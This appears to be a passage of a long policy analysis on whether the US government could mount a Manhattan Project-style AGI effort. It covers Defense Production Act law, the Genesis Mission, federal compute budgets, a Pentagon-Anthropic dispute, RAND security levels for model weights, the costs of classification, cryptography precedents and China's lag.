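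A retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily sell. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question, because a court might treat a company's choices about what its model will output as expression.

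An AGI project would probably want a copy of the model's weights instead, but that would be difficult to demand. Anthropic sells access to Claude and keeps the weights, and the regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for "an item not supplied". A supplier can also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it hasn't sold any for two years. This second exemption would seem to cover a lab's unreleased research models, which an AGI project would want most. The Commerce Department can override these exemptions, but it would then have to persuade a court that the act allowed it to.

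The maximum criminal penalty for disobeying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to worry a frontier lab, though its executives might fear prison. Rozenshtein expects that a lab would comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days.

### The steel seizure ruling

The main legal test for an outright takeover is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling on steel mills. On April 8, 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman argued that steel was indispensable to the war effort.

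The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6–3, in June. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president needs authority from either the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. When Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain and depends on the circumstances.

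A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would be in a weaker legal position than Truman in one respect. In 1952 the DPA still had a procedure for taking property, though Truman's lawyers considered it too slow. Congress let that procedure lapse in 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009. A court could reasonably take this as a sign that Congress didn't want presidents to have the power. The government could reply that letting a law expire is not the same as forbidding seizures. That argument might put the case in Jackson's uncertain middle category, but it would still be a weak legal basis for a project meant to last for years.

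One narrow exception is Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But it covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program, so it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model with millions of customers.

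Congress could remove most of the difficulty by passing a law. The Manhattan Project had the support of such a law, the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which expanded the military's authority to take private property. The Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners fairly. A sale of employee shares in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, which is about four years of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

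Voluntary agreements are a much easier legal route to consolidation. If the president asked and the labs were willing, they could share computing power and research under Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA), with protection from antitrust suits. In June 2026 Trump invoked the DPA for munitions and supply chains, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. He found conditions "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", the finding the act requires for voluntary agreements. A president could make the same finding about AI. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily, and Title VII would allow them to do so.

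The premise that a state could command the necessary resources is about half true. With enough money, the government could probably command a great deal of computing power, but it could not command the researchers. To get the models, it would need action by Congress or the companies' consent.

### The Genesis Mission

The government's own AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. Federal officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Malmgren predicts in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (2026) that the mission will start a scientific revolution.

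In the order, Trump told the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. Researchers would use it to train models on scientific data and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to work on the mission.

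In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects. The stated aim is to double America's scientific productivity, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the largest award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, a project at Idaho National Laboratory. Its researchers want to use AI to halve both the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one.

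Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission* reports that universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The Department of Energy says later selections brought the first-year total to 297.

This is a program to apply AI to science. The organizations closest to AGI take part mainly as suppliers, and the government isn't paying anyone to train a general model better than theirs. Researchers could achieve the program's goals, such as faster reactor design or new materials, with models that fall well short of AGI.

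The administration's term "Super Intelligence" can be confusing because Trump told agencies in September 2026 to use it for AI in general, as *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by saying that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. The website describes Genesis, the main federal program for AI in science, as the flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative, uniting 15 agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories.

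Genesis also has very little money by AI industry standards. MeriTalk reports that $293 million in research funding was available, an amount the four hyperscalers together spend on capital every three and a half hours. The White House put total federal commitments to the mission at $5 billion, or about two and a half days of the hyperscalers' capital spending.

Genesis could still grow into an AGI project. It is giving the Energy Department data, computers and staff that such a project could use, and the government's first outlay on atomic energy was only $6,000. But Genesis would first need a different goal, whereas the uranium research was already aimed in 1940 at finding out whether a bomb was possible.

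### Federal AI budgets and computing power

Other federal AI programs also spend little compared with the labs. Civilian agencies were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in 2024, about an eighth of what OpenAI alone will probably spend on research compute in 2026. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer called for at least $32 billion a year in civilian AI spending. Congress has not come close to that, and even $32 billion would be about a quarter of what the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would amount to today.

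The Pentagon asks for more money, but mostly for purposes other than building AGI. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones, which can use good AI models without contributing to AGI.

The Pentagon also requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027. That is more than twice the $13.1 billion or more that Congress had appropriated for the act since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The largest listed items are critical chemicals, minerals, and missiles and munitions. The request is slightly larger than Anthropic's current annual spending on research compute, so the government can ask for sums on this scale, but it hasn't done so to build AGI.

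The public share of AI computing power has been falling for years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the direction of the trend is clear. Governments and universities used to own many of the largest machines, but companies began building faster.

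El Capitan, the government's fastest supercomputer, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an Nvidia H100 for training AI. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 39 times as many. El Capitan is also busy with other work, because the government built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a bigger machine, Solstice, which it would rely on Nvidia and Oracle to help build at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If each is worth about two and a half H100s, it would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to have the equivalent of about seven million by the end of 2026. The government's largest announced AI machine would have less than 4 percent of that one lab's computing power.

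### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government tested its powers over a frontier lab in early 2026. In July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's contract banned the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

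Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), the government threatened at that meeting to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would discourage other contractors from using it, or to invoke the DPA and use the software anyway.

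These threats were hard to reconcile. As Rozenshtein points out, one was based on the idea that Anthropic's technology was a danger to the military, and the other on the idea that it was essential to the military.

Anthropic didn't give in. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the DPA threat on Friday and chose the supply-chain designation, with a six-month transition during which Anthropic would keep serving the military. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

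The government had a law that might have forced Anthropic to cooperate, but it stopped doing business with Anthropic instead. It may have doubted that it would win in court, or decided that other labs could meet its needs. Rozenshtein wrote during the dispute that most of Anthropic's leading competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so the Pentagon had alternatives. If a project needed all the leading labs, the government could not replace one that refused.

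The Pentagon had little financial leverage over Anthropic, which could afford to lose it as a customer. Anthropic's contract could have paid at most $200 million, and at its third-quarter 2026 pace the company spends that much on compute in less than two days.

The dispute also makes consolidation look harder. In a discussion of the USCC's recommendation, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one commenter worried that the executive branch might pick a single lab for political reasons and give it a lot of money under a vague contract. This has been easier to imagine since February 2026. Any project that left out Anthropic would lose one of the world's two or three best AI research teams.

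### Early access, export controls and the Accord

The government had more success restricting what companies did. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which helps explain how export controls could affect a service with American users.

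That order took two of the world's best models off the market for 19 days. It is probably the clearest case of the government commanding a frontier lab, but it required much less from Anthropic than an AGI project would, because a company can withdraw a product without doing any new work.

In the same month, Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. After what happened on June 12, a lab would have good reason to treat such a request as more than a suggestion. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the system works. The Information (2026), in *Trump Administration Refuses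 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, reported in early November that officials would not disclose the details.

Companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

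State control of an AGI project can range from funding through direction to ownership or management. Most of what the government did in 2026 doesn't fit anywhere on that scale, because it regulated finished models and company safety practices:

| Government action | What the government got | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, from November 2025 | AI research tools and projects in science | State-funded, partly state-run, but not for AGI |
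| Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic, February 2026 | No change to Anthropic's terms | A failed attempt to direct how the military could use a model |
| Export-control order, June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Withdrawal of two models for 19 days | Compulsory regulation of products |
| Executive order on early access, June 2026 | A look at top models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary on paper, with strong pressure to comply |
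| White House Accord, September 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary regulation |

None of the last four told a lab what to research or gave it more computing power. If anything, they could slow the labs down a little. Trump also seems to see the DPA as a way to restrain AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports him saying that the DPA and other existing laws already give the government the power to rein in AI threats, although experts warned that nobody had tested those laws on frontier models.

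Regulation could eventually lead to a state project. Officials who see every major model a month early will learn a lot about what the labs can do, and may decide they want more control. The government could also conclude that oversight gives it enough influence without the cost of running a project itself. Both outcomes seem plausible, and the events of 2026 don't show which is more likely.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

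Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. As of December 5, 2026, the United States doesn't have one, but the forecast could still come true by the end of 2028.

He was right that companies would spend enormous sums and that officials would begin to treat frontier models as a national security matter. The administration had promised to remove barriers to AI but later ordered models off the market. His more specific predictions have not come true. The labs, the cloud companies and the government have not formed a joint venture, the leading researchers have not moved to a secure site, and Congress has not funded such a project.

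Congress could act quickly in an emergency, but the ordinary budget process would use up much of the remaining time. The current stopgap law bars the Pentagon from funding new production of items it didn't fund in fiscal 2026 or earlier, according to GovConWire. Fiscal 2028 starts in October 2027, which would leave 15 months to set up the project. Even during a world war, the Manhattan Project took about two and a half years to go from its first funding to Army command.

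On the evidence so far, a project like the one Aschenbrenner described looks unlikely by the end of 2028, though far from impossible. He argued that a jump in capabilities would force the government to start one. Capabilities did jump in 2026, but the government responded with export controls, early access and auditors. A much bigger shock, such as a major attack using AI or proof that China was ahead, could produce a different response.

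The words "some form" are also vague. If Congress gave the labs a few billion dollars in 2027 and officials called it a Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner could claim he was right. A fairer test would require two things that Genesis lacks: a stated goal of AGI or superintelligence, and a government that directs the work or pools the labs' computing power.

Forecasting markets have the same problem of definition. In 2024, commenters discussing the USCC's recommendation pointed to a question about a US "Manhattan-like project" on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. One of them noted that trading was light, so the price would have been weak evidence. The price would also depend on how the question defined such a project, because a large federal AI program of any kind is much likelier than one in which the government takes charge of the labs.

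## What classification would protect and what it would cost

Even if a government could gather the chips and the labs, it would have to decide how much of the work to keep secret. The case for a classified project depends on secrecy doing more good than harm. The benefit would be fewer thefts of model weights and the research methods behind them by rival states. Most of the harm would be to the research, because secrecy rules limit who can work on a project, whom they can talk to and who can use the results.

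### Protecting model weights

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive and copying one is cheap. A thief with the weights and enough chips to run them has a working model, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from AI labs, security companies and government about how to prevent this. It sorted defenses into five levels, according to the attackers they should stop:

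| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Software that makes it hard for staff to copy weights |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
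| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. Off-the-shelf products and standard practice couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Such a state's hackers may be years ahead of public knowledge, and some of the equipment needed to stop them didn't exist yet. RAND thought a lab would probably need help from the national security agencies, because level 5 requires protection equivalent to what the government gives its most sensitive intelligence. Those agencies already run isolated networks, vet staff and study foreign hackers.

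Working at level 5 would be inconvenient. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. The operator makes its own equipment or buys it from extremely reliable suppliers, and hardware blocks most communication. If something important breaks, staff can't plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says some labs still had weights on researchers' own laptops, which falls short even of level 2.

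The defenders' main advantage is the size of the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a slow connection can make theft impractical. If the hardware let only 100 kilobytes a second out of the room, copying two terabytes would take about 230 days, but the same connection could carry text answers to roughly 500 people at once. That would be enough for a research team, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive.

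They also disagreed about the top levels as a whole. Some thought level 3 would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the latter are right, government help would achieve very little.

Security can be improved without a classified project. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach that level. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first version of detailed requirements for data centers, written with researchers' productivity in mind. The government could help a company guard its data centers and vet the few people with direct access to the weights, while everyone else worked under ordinary company rules.

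### Protecting research methods

Research methods are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five security levels to cover methods, with advice from 20 experts. Weights can stay on a few servers, but methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable methods are also easy to explain. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

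The study lists 44 ways to steal methods. Its experts worried most about people, including spies on the staff and loyal employees who say too much at conferences. A stolen method can improve every model a rival trains afterward, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. But the rival needs chips and good engineers to use the method.

Outsiders can work out some methods just by using a product. Once OpenAI had released a model that reasoned at length before answering, everyone could see that the idea worked. A classified project that released nothing would prevent this, and it would also stop rivals from training on its models' answers, which ordinary corporate security can't do for a model on sale to the public.

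Level 3 for methods means formal compartments, programs to detect disloyal staff and a ban on personal devices for research, which is about what defense contractors already do. Level 4 adds limits on foreign travel, remote work and what employees publish, and requires staff to report certain relationships. Level 5 requires clearances or an equivalent check for people working on the most sensitive methods, bans remote work on them, and may require some staff to live on site. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would be costly, but not on whether protecting the methods was worth the cost.

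### Clearances and foreign-born researchers

Non-citizens can't get US security clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *Can a Non-Citizen Work in a National Security Job* (2020). The government occasionally gives a permanent resident limited access to classified information for a specific need. Naturalized citizens are eligible, and Tully Legal's *Security Clearance Issues for Dual Citizens* explains that a second citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself.

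Foreign influence is a leading reason for security clearance denials. The US Army says that having a close relative who is a foreign citizen or lives abroad could disqualify an applicant. Most people who came to the United States as adults probably have such a relative.

*Voices of Innovation*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The study is several years old, and about three-quarters of the top researchers it covered worked at universities.

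More recent evidence from companies supports the same conclusion. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. The Institute for Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration* reports that of the 42 American companies on a 2025 list of top AI startups, 25 had an immigrant founder, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

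These figures record where researchers were born or educated, but a clearance depends on citizenship, so they don't show how many people a classified project would lose. Eleven star hires also aren't a representative sample. But the loss could easily be large. If half of a lab's researchers were foreign-born and half of those weren't citizens, the rules would exclude a quarter of the researchers, even before anyone was denied a clearance over relatives abroad.

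A president could relax the rules on clearing foreign nationals, most of which come from executive orders and agency directives. The Manhattan Project made similar exceptions for people it needed. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first reactor. But the project also relied on Britain's vetting of Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

Researchers who couldn't get clearances would have to work somewhere else. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States has been good at keeping top Chinese-origin AI researchers who already work there, but that more of China's talented researchers now seem to stay in China. A project that shut immigrants out of the most interesting work would give them a reason to leave and take their knowledge with them.

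### Pay

Federal law caps most civil servants' salaries at just under $200,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people get offers like that, but an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab can earn several times the federal cap.

The federal pay cap would matter most if researchers became government employees. A project that worked through contractors could pay much more. Some federal contracts limit how much of an employee's pay the government will reimburse, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Congress might dislike the salaries, but paying 1,000 researchers $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, less than 2 percent of a Manhattan-scale budget of $125 billion.

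Lab employees' shares would be harder to replace. Their value depends on investors expecting the company's business to grow, and a classified lab might have no business at all.

### Compartments

At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive research compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly hard for AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

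Suppose one team changes the mix of training data, and months later another team finds that reinforcement learning no longer works as well. In an open lab, someone who knows both teams' results might see the connection. If the teams are in separate compartments, each knows only its own results, and only a few managers could connect the two. Leo Szilard complained of much the same problem in the wartime work on uranium-235.

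AI tools make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase can reveal restricted material to someone who isn't cleared to see it, and security staff at frontier labs already worry about this. A project could give each compartment its own assistant, but each assistant would then have less information to work with. As AI agents do more of the research, how much they are allowed to read will matter more.

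Tadepalli's model of research gives a rough idea of the damage. If a project kept the same compute but lost 30 percent of its research labor, through departures or duplicated work, its progress would slow by about 18 percent. Losing half would slow it by about 32 percent. These estimates assume that the people who leave are average. Losing the best researchers would slow progress more.

Milder compartmentalization has much smaller drawbacks. At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it.

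### Paying users

OpenAI's revenue is running at about $40 billion a year. If a classified project took the company's products off the market, the government would have to replace that money or accept fewer chips. Replacing OpenAI's revenue alone would use about a third of a $125 billion annual budget.

Users also find faults that developers miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people excessively. OpenAI's standard evaluations hadn't caught the problem, though some of its testers had felt something was off. Users complained almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A classified project could pay testers and let cleared officials use its models, but this group would be smaller and less varied than ChatGPT's users.

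*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful general-purpose technology. Gibbons worries about release because people can use a public model to attack infrastructure or help develop biological weapons. Keeping the best models from the public would therefore reduce misuse, but also useful feedback. The reduction in misuse is a point in favor of classification for anyone who thinks the next generation of models will be very dangerous.

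### Outside scrutiny

Good security depends partly on outsiders. RAND's level 2 includes external reviews and rewards for people who report flaws, and level 3 includes attacks by an elite outside team. A classified project could give some outside experts clearances, but they couldn't publish what they found, so other experts couldn't check it. Auditors like those that companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord would face the same restriction.

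*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes internal checks for a project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of new models. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. Staff who thought the project was going wrong could use a formal dissent channel, where someone else would present their case so they could stay anonymous.

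The proposal also borrows from CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could alert leaders quickly if a model showed a dangerous new ability.

A board that could stop a training run would have more power than any outside evaluator has over a private lab today. But its members would depend on the project for their information, and politicians would choose them. If they failed, the public would have few ways to find out. An employee of a private lab who takes a safety concern to a reporter risks being fired or sued, but an employee of the project could go to prison if doing so revealed classified information.

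### What a project could not hide

A very large AI project would be easy to see. The pooled training run that Berg and Ho described would need about 15 gigawatts. Even if it were split among several sites, it would need power plants, transmission lines and cooling equipment that commercial satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already uses satellite images to track the largest private data centers.

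Chip orders would also reveal the project. A DX rating would pass from Nvidia to its suppliers, and many firms would therefore learn that the government was buying on a huge scale. Nvidia's other customers would notice when their own chips arrived late.

People would also notice if researchers went quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Today's best-known AI researchers post constantly on social media and speak at conferences. If a few hundred of them stopped in the same month, outsiders would guess that they were working on a secret project.

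A project could still hide its methods and how capable its models were. Other governments would know roughly how much compute it had but not how close it was to AGI, and they might well assume it was close.

### Secret work by private companies

Supporters of a classified project can answer some of these objections. Private contractors ran the Manhattan Project's big plants, so classified research doesn't have to be done by civil servants. Companies with security clearances have built some very advanced machines since then. Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the Air Force didn't acknowledge it until 1988. The government didn't acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates its spy satellites, until 1992.

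These examples show that companies can lead the world in difficult engineering while working in secret. But those companies could hire people eligible for clearances from the beginning, the government was the only customer, and the F-117 didn't need feedback from the public. A frontier lab would have to replace part of its staff and give up much of its business while trying to stay ahead.

The labs' own behavior is a closer precedent. They keep many of their methods secret and hold back some of their strongest models. For example, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published discoveries in cryptography made by an internal research version of Claude. A lab can evidently do excellent research with a model the public has never used.

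A classified project could do the same, and it could sell an older model to earn money and learn from users. That would considerably reduce the drawbacks of secrecy. But its researchers would still need clearances, and it would need the government's permission to publish a discovery, whereas Anthropic published one without it.

### A test case: cryptography

Cryptography allows a comparison of secret and open research, because governments have worked on it in secret for decades while academics and companies have worked on it in the open. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key encryption, anyone can encode a message using a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key needed to decode it. Browsers rely on this whenever they open a secure website.

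Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption before anyone outside the agency. James Ellis proposed it as early as 1970, and GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) credits Cocks with a 1973 version of what became RSA, and Williamson with a 1974 method much like Diffie-Hellman. RSA and Diffie-Hellman are still in wide use. The NSA credits the 1973 system to Ellis instead, but both accounts put GCHQ first.

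Outsiders independently caught up in 1976 and 1977, so GCHQ's lead in working methods was about two to four years. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman didn't know about the British work.

GCHQ got little out of its lead. Schneier argues that its researchers found the mathematics but "never understood its significance". The great advantage of public-key encryption is that it lets strangers communicate securely, which soldiers rarely need because they get their keys through the chain of command. GCHQ also didn't think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The first military device to use public-key encryption came in the 1980s, long after academics had developed the subject in public.

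GCHQ's later work on lattices is more encouraging for secret research. A lattice is a repeating grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is so hard that cryptographers hope even a quantum computer can't do it. GCHQ secretly designed an encryption scheme, Soliloquy, that used a simplified lattice to make keys shorter. In 2013 its researchers found that a quantum computer could break the scheme, and they abandoned it.

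GCHQ researchers published a vague sketch of the attack in 2014. Quanta Magazine's *A Tricky Path to Quantum-Safe Encryption* (2015) describes how outside cryptographers then spent almost a year working out how the attack worked and which other schemes it threatened. The GCHQ researchers had spotted the danger first but hadn't worked out many of the details, and they learned much more about it after publishing.

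On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One describes a new quantum attack on the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US encryption standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. The attack is far from practical. Martin reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels. An outside panel of cryptographers found that the attack provides no new way to break lattice-based encryption with ordinary computers, but expected researchers to make the quantum attack more efficient.

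Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and gave no details. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, then confirmed a valid new discovery, separate from Anthropic's published work. It had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

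The government therefore kept a dangerous result secret without running the lab that found it. Private companies did the research and told officials, who could start protecting the affected systems before the details became public. This approach wouldn't work with a company that refused to cooperate, but it is far less burdensome than classifying all of a company's work.

The lattice attack shows that a private lab's model can make important discoveries in a field that governments have studied secretly for decades. But the lab may not have been ahead of those governments. The NSA or GCHQ might have known about the attack for years, and outsiders might not find out until the 2040s or later. The public record leaves out secret successes, so open research will tend to look better than it should compared with secret research. The British statement that the other discovery was new is slight evidence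 that the agencies hadn't already found it, but an agency might not admit to having known.

Cryptography is also much easier to do in secret than AI. Three mathematicians at GCHQ discovered public-key encryption with hardly any equipment, whereas an AGI project needs vast data centers and a large staff. Cryptography was mostly a government activity at the time, so GCHQ was already at the frontier.

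### Starting from behind or classifying the leaders

Private labs lead AI development, so a government that hired its own researchers and began a secret project from scratch would have few secrets worth stealing at first. Foreign spies would do better to target OpenAI or Anthropic, and the secrecy would mainly make it harder for the project to hire people. At level 4, its staff couldn't use AI coding assistants that run outside the project's own network, so they would need a copy of a frontier lab's weights or have to use a weaker model. Without the labs' compute and people, such a project would probably stay behind.

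Classifying the leading labs would protect something valuable from the first day, but most of the drawbacks would also begin then. Researchers who couldn't get clearances would leave knowing valuable methods. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateur attackers could exploit former employees, and classification would create many more former employees. The threat of prosecution would keep some of them quiet, but the law would be hard to enforce abroad.

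The estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that a rival able to study the leader's products might cancel a 4.5-fold compute advantage in about seven months, while one that couldn't might take about ten. Secrecy would therefore add about three months to the project's lead. But if the project's research ran 18 percent slower, it would lose about two months of progress a year, which would use up the extra lead in about a year and a half. A 32 percent slowdown would use it up in less than ten months.

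This very rough calculation leaves out the strongest argument for classification, which is that a single theft of the weights could eliminate a lead all at once, while slower research reduces it gradually. If the stolen model were powerful enough to decide a war, preventing that theft could be worth years of slower research.

That is a reason to protect the weights of the most capable models as strictly as possible, but a much weaker reason to classify a whole lab. Some of RAND's experts thought that a few dozen people, at most, should have access to the weights, and the government could vet that many without making thousands of researchers get clearances. If the race lasts more than a year or two, classifying all of a lab's research would probably do more harm than good.

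## How rival states and companies would respond

Even if a state project gathered the chips, recruited the labs and kept its secrets, it could still fail because a rival caught up with it or stopped it. If it absorbed the big American labs, its main rival would be China. American companies already lead Chinese ones without a state project, but only by months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

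*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far models that anyone can download trail the leading models. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index of AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The 93-day figure is less exact than it looks. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterward because no better open-weight model came out. The method may also understate the gap. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models in steps, so a follower's score rarely equals any leader's exactly. Raschka counts from the first proprietary model that matched or beat the follower. If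 that model was clearly better, the leaders had probably passed the follower's level some time earlier.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the choice of tests. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's center for evaluating AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics competitions, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a software test that CAISI had kept private, and 32 percent to 71 percent on hacking problems. CAISI's estimate is probably better because the center committed to its tests before seeing the results.

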